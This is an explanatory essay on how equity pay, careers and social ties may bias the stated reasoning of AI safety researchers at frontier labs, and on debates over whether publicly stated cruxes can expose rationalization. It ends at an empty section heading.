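# Conflicts of interest and rationalization in the stated reasoning of safety researchers at AI companies

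## How safety researchers at AI companies are paid, and what they are asked to state

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, which many who work on it think could be on the scale of human extinction. Much of it happens inside labs, the companies that develop frontier AI models (the most capable of their day), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs earn money by building and selling more capable AI, and they pay safety staff partly in shares. So the people who judge whether a model is too dangerous to release often gain financially when the company releases it. This is a conflict of interest, meaning that a person's money, career or ties could sway a judgment that others rely on, whether or not they do.

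These researchers also belong to a community that expects its members to explain their decisions. Someone who takes a job at a lab will often write a public post about why, and strangers will criticize it in detail. Members of the community have long disagreed about whether such a post shows how its author decided or only how well she writes.

### The work and the pay

Some safety staff train models to behave well, for instance with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers people rate highly. Others study what goes on inside a model, test it before release for dangerous abilities such as skill at cyberattacks, or write the safety reports that labs publish. This work can delay a product, but it can also improve one, since customers want a model that does what they ask.

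Salaries are high by academic standards. The median technical salary at OpenAI is about five times the average computer science PhD stipend, according to the Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. But the larger sums are in equity. Labs grant stock options, which let employees buy shares at a preset price, and restricted stock units, which become shares if the employee stays long enough.

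Anthropic's equity is now the easiest to value, because its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Employee options and stock units cover about 2.8 billion shares. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) calculates that they are worth $232.5 billion at the offer price, or an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. That is before tax and before what option holders must pay for their shares. Early hires also pull up the average. At least 400 of them hold $100 million or more, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026), so a safety researcher who joined last year presumably has far less than the average.

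Still, the average gives some idea of the exposure. It is about 528,000 shares per employee, so each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the average holding by about half a million dollars. The shares first traded publicly at $111.50 on a Thursday morning and closed at $81.91 the following Tuesday, November 24, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). That drop reduced the paper value of the average holding by more than $15 million.

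Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. A researcher who came to doubt the company this winter would therefore have to keep most of her stake in it. The seven co-founders were each able to sell about $280 million of stock at the offer price, but they must wait longer than other employees to sell the rest.

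OpenAI is still private, so its staff sell their shares through tender offers, in which the company or outside investors buy them at a set price. Stock pay there averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Startups use these sales partly to retain staff, Fortune (2025) noted in its report on an OpenAI sale held while Meta was offering researchers at rival companies nine-figure pay packages. By June 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out a combined $14 billion, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026). MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI reportedly completes $7B employee share buyback at $852B valuation* cites a Bloomberg report of a $7 billion OpenAI buyback. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose share price depends on search and advertising as well as AI, so a safety team's findings are probably less closely tied to its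 members' wealth there.

Not all of this money will stay with the people who earned it. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a program for donating shares, and the company adds three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee pledges, or one for one for newer staff, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The news site TechCrunch put the staff pledges at about $23 billion and the matching shares at $53 billion, with the stock at $95. The co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, though Anthropic describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Every one of these sums rises and falls with the share price. A researcher who plans to keep nothing for herself can therefore still want the price to go up, for the sake of the charities. (Whether pledging shares, or refusing them,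 protects a person's judgment is something lab researchers and their critics argue about.)

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with regulators on October 26, a required step before it could sell shares to the public. The company is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

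According to the filing, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. On most other matters that go to a stockholder vote, the co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Employees get their own class of stock, which carries votes on a few matters and no claim on profits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

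Mowshowitz also thought the filing only briefly covered existential risk, the danger that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, and that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company. He interpreted the core of the business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. This is one commentator's reading of a long legal document, but if he is right, the value of a safety researcher's shares depends on the kind of progress that many safety researchers consider the most dangerous.

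### Careers, friends and access

Pay is the easiest tie between safety researchers and AI companies to measure, but researchers also depend on the companies for access to frontier models. Training one took more than 100,000 specialized chips in 2025, far more than any university could afford, and outsiders cannot freely inspect the best models. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry if they want to study the state of the art. Researchers who leave a lab can therefore lose access to the models they study as well as their salary. Some researchers also enjoy machine learning, and a long halt to frontier development would take away work they are good at.

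AI safety is a small field, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a frontier lab. A researcher who publicly calls a lab reckless may therefore be criticizing a friend or housemate.

Groups that might be expected to act as a check on the labs have similar ties. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has a founder and several researchers who came from labs. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is a former OpenAI employee who later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January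 2024. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported all this. Dustin Moskovitz, who formed Coefficient Giving with his wife, Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, Pollard reported.

More such ties may form. Much of the money for independent safety work comes from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to wherever it does the most good. Some observers expect nonprofits linked to that movement to gain most from Anthropic's newly rich staff. If they are right, some of the outside groups that assess Anthropic could come to depend partly on gifts of its stock. None of this shows that anyone's judgment has been compromised, and Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these tensions in good faith. Transformer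 itself was more worried. It argued that the ties create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, and warned that people in such a close circle may mistake groupthink for truth.

### Cruxes, theories of impact and the norm of stating them

Suppose a researcher, Nora, joins a lab and explains why on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers publish and argue. "Safety work needs frontier models," she writes. She wants to study how models act when given signs that nobody is watching, and believes only the newest models do anything worth studying. She adds that she would quit if outside researchers got the same access, or if two years passed without her team's findings changing any release.

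The explicit-reasoning norm is the expectation that researchers publicly state the cruxes and models behind their choices. A crux is a belief that, if proved false, would change the person's decision, and a model is their picture of how the world works. One of the cruxes Nora has stated is that she could not do the work as well from outside a lab. She may find out quickly whether that is true, since access varies within labs and some employees report having little more than academics do. She has also hinted at a theory of impact, a stated account of how a piece of work should make AI go better. Hers is that better tests would help a lab catch a dangerous AI model in time.

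Posts like Nora's tend to use similar arguments. Many rely on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the person had acted otherwise. For example, if she turned the job down, someone less careful would take it. Some argue that a pause today might only lead to a bigger jump later because it would create an overhang, which is unused room for fast AI progress, such as spare hardware, that developers could suddenly use. After two years, Nora might write a retrospective, a public account of what she believed when she decided, what has happened since, and what she got wrong.

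Not everyone can write such a post. Nora's colleague may be pursuing illegible research, work whose value its author cannot yet explain in a way others can check. He has a strong hunch that may be right, but no argument for it.

### Lying, rationalizing and being wrong

Suppose access to frontier models turns out to matter much less than Nora wrote. At least three explanations for her post would be consistent with its text.

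Nora may have lied, knowing that she took the job for the pay. Or she may have rationalized, which means giving reasons for a choice or belief that are not what produced it, often sincerely. In that case, she believes her own post even though the pay decided the matter. Or she may have made an honest error, because the belief about access that led her to take the job was false. Motivated reasoning overlaps with rationalization but happens at a different point. People reason this way when they steer, usually without noticing, toward a conclusion they want. It could have shaped how Nora weighed the evidence on access long before she had a decision to defend.

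One way to tell honest error, rationalization and lying apart is to see what Nora does if the reason she gave as decisive for staying turns out to be wrong. If she made an honest error, she should leave, or at least reconsider. If she was rationalizing, she will probably find a new reason, such as the lab's need for careful people. The test is far from conclusive, because an honest person may well acquire a second good reason to stay during two years at a lab. A liar would also give a new reason, and only something like a private message would reveal the lie.

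Why someone holds a belief is also a separate question from whether it is true. Even if Nora took the job for the salary, her claim that frontier access is vital to safety work could still be true. Showing that it is true would not prove that it was her reason for taking the job.

### Four ways an employer can shape what its staff say

Suppose four out of five safety researchers who speak publicly at some lab think the lab makes the world safer, while researchers elsewhere split evenly on the question. This difference alone doesn't show that the lab has distorted people's judgment, because an outsider could see the same four out of five for several reasons. In a team of 40, the lab might have hired 32 people who already agreed and 8 who did not. It might have hired 20 of each, after which 15 of the doubters quit. All 40 might have stayed, with 12 of the 20 doubters changing their minds. Or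 nobody might have left or changed their mind, but 15 of the 20 doubters keep quiet in public.

Fore reported that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. A company that recruits for belief in its mission may get a like-minded team without changing anyone's mind. Testing whether hiring explains the pattern would require knowing what people thought before they applied, and what those who turned the lab down or never applied thought. Old posts and papers help, but even early writings may be biased, since a student who hopes for a lab job already has a reason to like labs.

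Finding out who stays requires looking at whole cohorts, including people who leave without writing about it. Money could encourage employees to stay or to leave, since unvested shares are a reason to stay, while sudden wealth makes it easy to quit. *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, a newsletter by Palazzolo published the day Anthropic's shares began trading, discussed whether this wealth would lead staff to leave. Staff will be able to sell freely in 2027. If many doubters leave in the following months, the shares were probably a reason some of them had stayed.

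A change of belief is harder to establish. It requires comparing the same person's views at two dates with those of a similar person who stayed outside, because everybody's opinions about AI have shifted in the past few years. Even a clear change after joining has an innocent explanation, because people inside labs see things that outsiders do not, and Nora may have learned something. Randomly assigning researchers to employers would settle the question, but nobody does this.

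Contracts, review rules and comparisons of drafts with published versions are useful evidence of what staff may say in public, and testimony also helps. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts, mostly to check how they would look. The same person said that researchers avoid projects they do not expect to get cleared, in which case there is no draft to compare. This account is anonymous and covers one company. An anonymous survey of staff could test how common such silence is, since doubters might answer freely. It would not by itself detect a change of belief, because people who had come to agree with the company would give the same answer in private as in public.

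## The case that stated cruxes expose motivated reasoning

Readers can't inspect Nora's motives, but they can save her post and check in two years whether she did what she said she would do. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) makes the fullest recent argument for holding researchers to such statements. Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. He argues that safety researchers at the big labs sped up AI development while calling their work alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He thinks many of them fooled themselves with counterfactuals, because the future could go in so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find one in which the job she wants turns out to help. He writes that money, prestige and power were a large part of why he himself joined OpenAI.

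Near the end of the essay, Ngo proposes as a remedy that people who make complicated decisions state their cruxes. Others should expect them to admit it when events disprove those beliefs, or to say publicly that their cruxes have changed. He also wants influential researchers to write retrospectives. He doesn't trust any institution to judge the results, so he asks individuals to demand honest public conversations and use the answers to choose whom to work for, fund and associate with.

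### How a failed crux becomes evidence

Nora said she would quit if two years passed without her team's findings changing any release. Suppose that happens. She could resign. She could write that she no longer thinks releases are the right measure, perhaps because other labs have adopted her team's tests, and give a new condition for leaving. Or she could stay and say nothing.

Resigning is strong evidence that she meant what she wrote, since someone who took the job for the pay would be unlikely to give it up to honor an old post. Changing her crux is weaker evidence, because writing a new post takes little effort, but it leaves a record, and readers will notice if she keeps changing it. Silence counts against her, and readers can observe it without guessing at her motives.

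Suppose a reader thinks Nora is equally likely to be honest or rationalizing. The reader also thinks honest people fail to acknowledge a dead crux 30% of the time, because they are busy or embarrassed, and rationalizers fail to do so 80% of the time. After one silence, the odds that Nora is rationalizing are 8 to 3, or about 73%. After a second silence, about an unrelated crux, they are 64 to 9, or about 88%. But if her lab forbids staff to discuss releases, honest people might stay silent 70% of the time, and one silence would raise the probability only from 50% to 53%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but one lapse probably shouldn't settle much, while a record over several years could.

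The evidence is also stronger when many people state cruxes. If the cruxes of 40 lab researchers fail and 38 of them find new reasons to stay, while people outside the labs rarely find new reasons to join, it is hard to believe that everyone is responding only to the arguments.

The comments on Ngo's essay contain a small example of such checking. He had written that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was unwilling while at OpenAI to hold back even the "scaling laws" paper, which drew academics' attention to how close advanced AI might be. Commenters replied that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo said he still found the story confusing, but he retracted the claim in the essay. His claim was specific enough for strangers to check, and he corrected it publicly, though retracting a claim about someone else is much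 easier than giving up a job.

### Dates, names and specific claims

Without a dated statement, people end up arguing about what somebody used to believe, as happened in the same comments. A commenter whom Ngo calls Tom described people who set out to advance alignment faster than AI's capabilities, mostly advanced capabilities, and then said that getting safety-minded people into power would outweigh the harm. He thought such people should lose some credibility, but that what they had said at the start mattered. Another commenter guessed that Anthropic's founders had presented themselves from the beginning as ethical people worth empowering, though probably less than they do now. If the founders had published their cruxes when they started the company, the commenters could have checked them.

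Ngo also uses Anthropic as an example. He believes that Amodei originally intended the company not to advance AI capabilities. He argues that if Amodei had discussed this intention in public, employees and outsiders could have responded properly once Anthropic began advancing capabilities. He wrote that, as of August 2026, no employee had publicly resigned over the change.

Some cruxes rest on information that a lab keeps confidential. One commenter on the essay suggested a way to prove that you had a dangerous idea and kept it to yourself. You publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from a text, and later reveal the text so that anyone can confirm it matches. Nora could do the same with a confidential crux. She could also cheat by publishing hashes of ten contradictory cruxes and revealing only the flattering one, so readers would need to know how many she had posted.

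A crux also has to be specific. Nora's wording would let her claim that her findings "changed a release" even if the lab delayed a launch by only an afternoon. She would find it harder to evade a promise such as "I will leave unless, by June 2028, the lab has delayed at least one model by a month because of my team's work."

Ngo thinks cruxes are much more valuable when individuals state their own, because group statements tend to create "accountability sinks", where nobody in particular has to answer for a decision. Suppose all 40 members of Nora's team sign a letter saying they would reconsider their work if the lab weakened its testing, and the lab then weakens it. Each of them can find a reason not to reconsider. One signed out of solidarity, another never liked that paragraph, and a third is waiting to see what the others do. The wording is probably also vague, since 40 people had to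 agree on it. A joint letter may protect junior staff from retaliation, which is a decent reason to sign one, but readers can learn little from it about how any signatory reasons.

By these standards, Ngo's own crux is not very good. He thinks research is robustly valuable to the extent that it aims at deep scientific understanding and is done by people of high integrity. He says that if he sticks to this standard, or explains why he changed it, readers will have reason to trust that money and status aren't corrupting him in the usual ways. But he gives no date and no event that would prove him wrong, and researchers disagree about which work is deep. An Anthropic researcher who debated him in the comments thought he had a warped view of what robust science looks like. Ngo was more specific about Resolution, an organization that aims to solve alignment. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he wrote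 that events had made him think significantly less of it as a place for open-ended thinking about alignment, and readers can hold him to that if he later praises it.

### Where the norm came from

Before Ngo, Muehlhauser (2017) had argued that people should show their reasoning, in a guide for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He called this ideal reasoning transparency, and the person who reposted the guide on the Effective Altruism Forum described it as a key value of the movement. The guide starts from a reader's question about how much to change her mind in response to an analysis. To answer it, she needs to know the author's expertise, biases and conflicts of interest, how he did the research, what shortcuts he took, how confident he is in each claim, and what could change his mind. Muehlhauser recommends that writers open with a summary of their main conclusions, show which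 considerations matter most to those conclusions, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

For example, in a report on insomnia treatments, he wrote that he had found about 70 reviews of the research and thought the list was fairly complete. In a footnote, he made "fairly complete" specific enough that somebody could show it to be wrong, saying he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five reviews published before October 2015 that covered at least five randomized trials. In a report on consciousness, he told readers that he already held four key assumptions before he began and came away more convinced of them. He wrote that this might be because the arguments for them were better, or because he was as prone to confirmation bias as nearly everyone else. The equivalent for Nora would be to say that she had wanted to work at a lab since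 graduate school and that she owns its shares.

Supporters of reasoning transparency acknowledge that it has limits. One review of a malaria charity by the charity evaluator GiveWell has 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thinks that most analysts shouldn't document their work that thoroughly. He accepts an intuition or a vague impression as support if the writer labels it as one. Open Philanthropy's *How We're Thinking about Openness and Information Sharing* likewise rejected the goal of explaining every decision so fully that outsiders could understand and critique it. That goal suited GiveWell, whose main purpose is to make public recommendations, but not a funder trying to give as effectively as it could.

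Muehlhauser's advice covers how to write an analysis, but not whether the author later acts in line with that analysis. Oliver Habryka's *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality* (2019), written while he was working on LessWrong, is closer to what Ngo has in mind. Habryka defines integrity as acting in accordance with your stated beliefs.

Habryka once thought that a community should give power to its best thinkers. He changed his mind because he came to believe that whether people get an important question right depends largely on whether they earn money and social approval for being accurate about it. The same person can be excellent in one area and badly wrong in another, and positions of power tend to come with especially bad incentives. If Habryka is right, a researcher's skill at understanding neural networks is weak evidence that she can judge whether her employer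 makes the world safer. Stating his principles was also useful to Habryka himself. A person who professes principles unrelated to her real motives will eventually act against them, so trying to state principles he would actually follow pushed him to work out what motivated him.

Habryka also worried that people who get punished for abandoning a stated principle will cling to it long after the evidence has turned against it. One commenter on his post replied that acting on your current principles is generally good, while keeping the same principles forever is only sometimes good. The commenter was bothered that people almost always drop their principles silently, and noted that Jewish tradition discourages vows but has rituals for dissolving them. A public post saying "I no longer believe this" could serve the same purpose for a crux. Another participant added that principles have to last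 long enough for others to compare them with the person's actions, which often lag by a few weeks. Nora's results take years, so her cruxes would have to last longer.

Someone also has to check whether Nora keeps to her cruxes. Habryka thinks many well-meaning organizations go wrong by trying to answer to "the public". Somebody misunderstands a statement, so the organization says less, which leads to more misunderstanding, until only the public relations department speaks. He prefers a small group of trusted people who watch closely and visibly to a wider audience, as auditors do. This seems more workable for lab staff than the open public conversations Ngo wants, because a few outsiders could sign confidentiality agreements and then report whether Nora had kept to her cruxes. But Habryka also warns against choosing too few people, or people too similar to you. In a field as small as AI safety,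 the obvious candidates may be her friends.

### What readers can catch without knowing motives

Inconsistency is probably the easiest sign of motivated reasoning to spot. Ngo recalls OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer by reducing a hardware overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add hardware, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. A reader can see that the argument and the plan conflict, and ask Altman which he had given up, without concluding that he lied.

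Written reasoning can also reveal missing steps. Ngo complains that people often appeal to a counterfactual without saying what it is. He also worries about long chains of justification that never reach the outcome everyone wants. As a rough fix, he suggests sorting work by its distance from the problem. Type 1 work attacks the hard parts of alignment directly, type 2 aims to produce more type 1 work, type 3 aims to produce more type 2 work, and so on. Making a model better at coding so that a colleague can build tools for a third person to study alignment would be type 3 work. After a few years, readers could ask to see the type 1 research that resulted.

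Retrospectives can also have gaps. Ngo gives Paul Christiano some credit for writing one about his work on RLHF, and says that almost none of the field's other most influential people have done as much. But he objects that Christiano left out a striking result from a paper he co-wrote. Ngo argues that if Christiano had come to doubt the result, he should have said so, and that criticism holds whatever Christiano's motives were.

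Researchers may also fail to update. Nora might still be telling audiences that safety work requires a lab job a year after outside researchers got the same access she has. She may be lying or rationalizing, or she may not have thought about it since. A government official deciding whether to rely on her judgment doesn't need to know which. Habryka told a commenter that accountability helps people notice contradictions in their own beliefs and helps others predict what they will do. If Nora's stated reasons don't predict her behavior, the official should give them less weight.

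### Presuming rationalization

Some claims can never be tested. Nora says that a less careful person would have taken her job if she had turned it down, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Ngo made a stronger proposal for such cases in the comments on his essay. When a counterfactual is very hard to evaluate, he wants the community to treat appeals to it as rationalization by default, unless the speaker has shown a lot of integrity. He means enough integrity that others could be confident she would blow the whistle on an employer who behaved badly, or criticize her boss's research strategy if she thought it harmful.

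Ngo thinks the community has too often confused altruism with integrity, and he doesn't accept charitable donations as evidence that someone deserves trust. He would still be suspicious of an Anthropic employee who pledged most of her shares to charity. He gives much more weight to a record of standing up to powerful people when few others do. To his credit, he is also wary of his own counterfactuals. He declines to say with confidence that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because that would take the kind of large-scale reasoning he doesn't trust himself to do.

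A commenter whom Ngo calls Lukas agreed that counterfactuals are hard to reason about and that rationalization is probably not rare, but he saw no great alternative. He preferred a community in which people earnestly try to work out the effects of their choices, and sometimes rationalize, to one with norms strict enough to keep out all rationalized work. He thought such norms would require too much conformity and rule out too many strategies that might do good. Ngo answered that the community had a duty to find an alternative or else "go sit on a beach somewhere", rather than keep contributing to an unhealthy system. Lukas replied that the alignment community does more good than harm by a good margin, so it would make things worse if everyone left. They disagree about the norms partly because they disagree about how much good current safety work does, which is also a counterfactual that is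 hard to evaluate.

The exemption has its own problem. Jan Kulveit, whose Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague also studies AI safety, pointed out in the same comments that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. He wrote that in early 2023 his group came up with several ideas for making language models more capable, decided not to write them up, and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Many people admire Daniel Kokotajlo for the way he left OpenAI and warned about its risks. Kulveit argued that if Kokotajlo had been more farsighted and never joined, he would have struggled to get noticed at all. So under Ngo's rule, people who joined a lab and fell out with it could end up more trusted than people who stayed away. The rule would also put new graduates at a disadvantage, because they haven't yet had the chance to defy an employer.

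Another commenter thought that fear of rationalization should push people toward standard methods, such as mainstream economics, because others can check the work more easily. But economists think in terms of marginal effects, the style of reasoning Ngo most distrusts, so the commenter suspected that at least one of the two was wrong about which way that fear should push people.

Lukas mostly objects to a community that enforces the presumption. A reader can give less weight to Nora's claim about her replacement without anyone shunning her for it, and Nora can make the claim more credible by making part of it checkable. For instance, she could write down what she expects to find, then find out who took the last five safety jobs at her lab that other people had turned down. If those five people turned out to be as careful as she is, she would have one less reason to stay.

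## The case that fluent rationalization passes and tacit judgment fails

Asking Nora for her cruxes is useful only if sincere researchers, whose stated reasons determined their choice, tend to answer differently from rationalizers. Critics of the norm doubt that they do. An articulate rationalizer can write a specific, dated, sensible crux and believe it. Some sincere researchers can't write one because they chose their work on a judgment they can't yet put into words.

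### How incentives move beliefs

The worry about articulate rationalizers comes mainly from Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague. In the comments on *What just happened?*, he argued that people don't keep their desires and beliefs neatly apart. He thinks that hardly anyone consciously accepts a big salary in exchange for a higher risk of extinction, and that people's beliefs instead drift until the well-paid option seems harmless or even helpful. He calls this an "epistemic distortion field". In his view, intelligence doesn't protect anyone from it, because a clever person just produces "smarter justifications".

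Kulveit thinks everyone rationalizes somewhat, but he is more worried about beliefs that people never put into words, which he thinks also shift. Suppose Nora joined her lab believing there was a 20% chance that its models would cause a catastrophe. After two years of lunches with colleagues who think the chance is 3%, she finds that 20% sounds a bit hysterical and 5% sounds about right, though nobody argued her out of her old view. If she now writes down her cruxes, she will derive them correctly from the 5%, so a reader who checks every step won't find a mistake.

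Ngo writes that arguments about consequences provide "many degrees of freedom for rationalizations". Suppose Nora estimates the good her job does by multiplying five guesses: the chance that a model turns dangerous, the chance that her tests catch it, the chance that the lab listens, the chance that nobody else would have run the tests, and the harm that a delay would prevent. If she shades each guess in her favor by a factor of three, her estimate comes out 243 times higher, though each guess might still look defensible. Publishing the guesses would let readers dispute them, but it wouldn't show that she had shaded them, since honest people can easily differ by a factor of three on questions like these.

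Ngo compares such arguments to the pitch of an investor who says the stock market is in a bubble but offers to invest your money while it rises and sell before it falls. The plan could work in principle, but the result depends on what everyone else does, and they are making similar calculations.

Several commenters thought Kulveit was too pessimistic. One, whom Kulveit calls John, said he could probably earn ten times his income by working on AI capabilities, but he wanted to stay alive a lot more than he wanted a few million dollars. John has trained himself to notice when he is drawn to status and to treat the attraction as a trap. Another commenter took this as proof that not everyone rationalizes. Kulveit accepted that John could do this sensibly, and thought he and perhaps tens of people he knew could too, but his claim was about most people. Ngo didn't really disagree, but said he was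 writing for the few who are close to being able to resist, since a few leaders who do it well make it easier for others.

That doesn't help readers of Nora's post, because people who resisted the pull and people who only think they did will both say they resisted it. Kulveit's claim is also hard to test from outside, since Nora may have moved from 20% to 5% because she learned something. He argued from experience and gave no data, though psychologists have run experiments on whether ability makes bias worse. If he is right, a better kind of post probably wouldn't fix the problem. Kulveit guesses that the community should ultimately change the incentives rather than ask people to keep sacrificing themselves, which he thinks is unhealthy for most of them and bad for their research.

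### The clever arguer

LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, described a similar problem in *The Bottom Line* (2007). One of two boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B hires a clever arguer. He writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the lines above with the best arguments he can find. Those arguments may all be true, but they can't make his conclusion more likely to be right, because the diamond was already in one box or the other when he wrote it. How far to trust the conclusion depends on what led him to write it, which in this case was the owner's money.

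In a companion essay, *Rationalization*, Yudkowsky described rationalizing as starting with a conclusion and looking for evidence to support it, instead of reasoning from the evidence to a conclusion.

If Nora decided to take the job because of the pay, then she came up with her cruxes afterwards to justify the decision. A reader who checks whether they are clear and plausible is only judging how well she argues. In a comment on *The Bottom Line*, the economist Robin Hanson asked what would count as evidence that an author had written the conclusion first. For Nora, messages she sent before the lab made its offer would help. If she was telling friends a year earlier that safety work needs frontier models, the salary probably didn't produce that belief, though the hope of a salary might have.

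Yudkowsky didn't want readers to use *The Bottom Line* to dismiss anyone they disagreed with. In a reply under the essay, he explained that his main point was about what people should infer from their own conclusions. He joked that dismissing an opponent for "only arguing cleverly" is itself a clever argument, of the kind a paid arguer would use. According to another comment there, readers should still try to tell a clever arguer from a curious inquirer, whose conclusion is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Nora falls somewhere between the two. Her lab pays her to do research, not to defend her decision to work there, but it would be displeased if she publicly concluded that nobody should work there.

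### Telling people to leave

If Nora can't see the bias in her beliefs and readers can't find it in her arguments, writing a more careful post won't solve the problem. Some people conclude that safety researchers should leave the labs.

The most prominent of them is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make today's AI possible. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, a letter to the researchers who trained with him or on his work, Bengio (2026) admits that he engaged in motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could continue. He minimized his colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time. Only the release of ChatGPT convinced him that the field was much further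 along than he had assumed.

Bengio was a university professor during those years, so he didn't need a lab's shares to fool himself. He loved the work, and that was enough. A researcher who leaves a lab gives up the pay but may well keep the attachment. His story also gives Ngo's norm some support, because what he told himself included a factual belief about timing. He could have written it down with a date, and when events disproved it he did change his life. But colleagues who argued with him before then had got nowhere, which is roughly what Kulveit would predict. (Some former lab employees have described their own reasoning in similar terms.)

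Bengio says there are real reasons to stay, above all that people inside have far more information and resources than the public, and he asks them to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of the race. Still, he tells those who truly prioritize safety that it is time to go. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe AI, and he writes that it and similar groups lack time and "people like you". That gives him a conflict of interest too, though a much smaller one than a lab executive's, and it doesn't make his advice wrong.

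Joe Rogero works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI more capable than people. In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), he writes that he always says no when software engineers ask whether they should join a frontier lab. He thinks that most safety work at labs enables or excuses further scaling without addressing the hard problems, and that institutional pressure can distort everything employees think, do and say. He judges labs by whether they would notice that their efforts were failing and stop, rather than by their plans for avoiding extinction, all of which he considers terrible. He believes every major lab fails this test, and that anyone who joins one probably will too.

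That last step is hasty, because a company can fail to notice something that many of its employees notice, and some of them do quit. Rogero objects more to where the work is done than to the work itself. In a later comment, he said that he supports many forms of alignment research, including avenues he expects to fail.

Remmelt Ellen had made a similar case in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024). He argues, among other things, that working long hours at a for-profit company, among people paid the same way you are, makes it hard to keep thinking clearly about safety. His evidence for this is thin. A safety researcher at a lab offered to read his outline of the problem of controlling AI, asked him to send a reminder, and never got back to him, which busy people do everywhere.

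Ellen's other reasons don't depend on anyone's state of mind. He argues that safety researchers can't keep up while other engineers make models more complex and connect them to more of the world, that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help turn them into products, and that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealists and lobby politicians. If he is right about these, a researcher who understood her own motives perfectly could still do harm by taking the job. A staff member at the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours disagreed in the comments. He thought a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers.

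### Judging people by what they give up

Alongside his norm about cruxes, Ngo proposes giving more weight to sacrifices than to explanations, which a reader can do without telling everybody to quit. He thinks that improving the world takes enough integrity to sometimes move away from money, prestige or power. His examples include MIRI, which stopped publishing its research by default because it might have sped up AI capabilities, and Janus, who knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning) over a year before it became mainstream and, as Ngo understands it, kept fairly quiet about it for the same reason. Ngo thinks he deserves more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, when he had less money and prestige, than for leaving OpenAI.

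The logic is sound as far as it goes, since someone whose beliefs follow her financial interests will seldom act against them. But outsiders often misjudge how much a person gives up by acting. One commenter told Ngo that his contrarian essays had won him a lot of status, probably more respect than he had at OpenAI, so he too might be following incentives. Ngo agreed that people should be more skeptical of him and his strategies because he was giving the advice with money and prestige he had earned at OpenAI. Resigning from Anthropic may likewise be a smaller sacrifice for an early employee with $40 million in sellable shares than turning down the company's offer is for a new graduate with debts.

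Outsiders may not see any sacrifice. Another commenter noted that usually nobody can distinguish people who decided not to join a lab from those who lacked the credentials to get in.

A sacrifice doesn't show good judgment either, since people can give up money for a bad idea. A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team had also pushed EleutherAI, an open research group, not to publicize chain-of-thought prompting widely. Looking back, the commenter wasn't sure this had made any difference or would be worth doing again.

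### Hunches that come before their reasons

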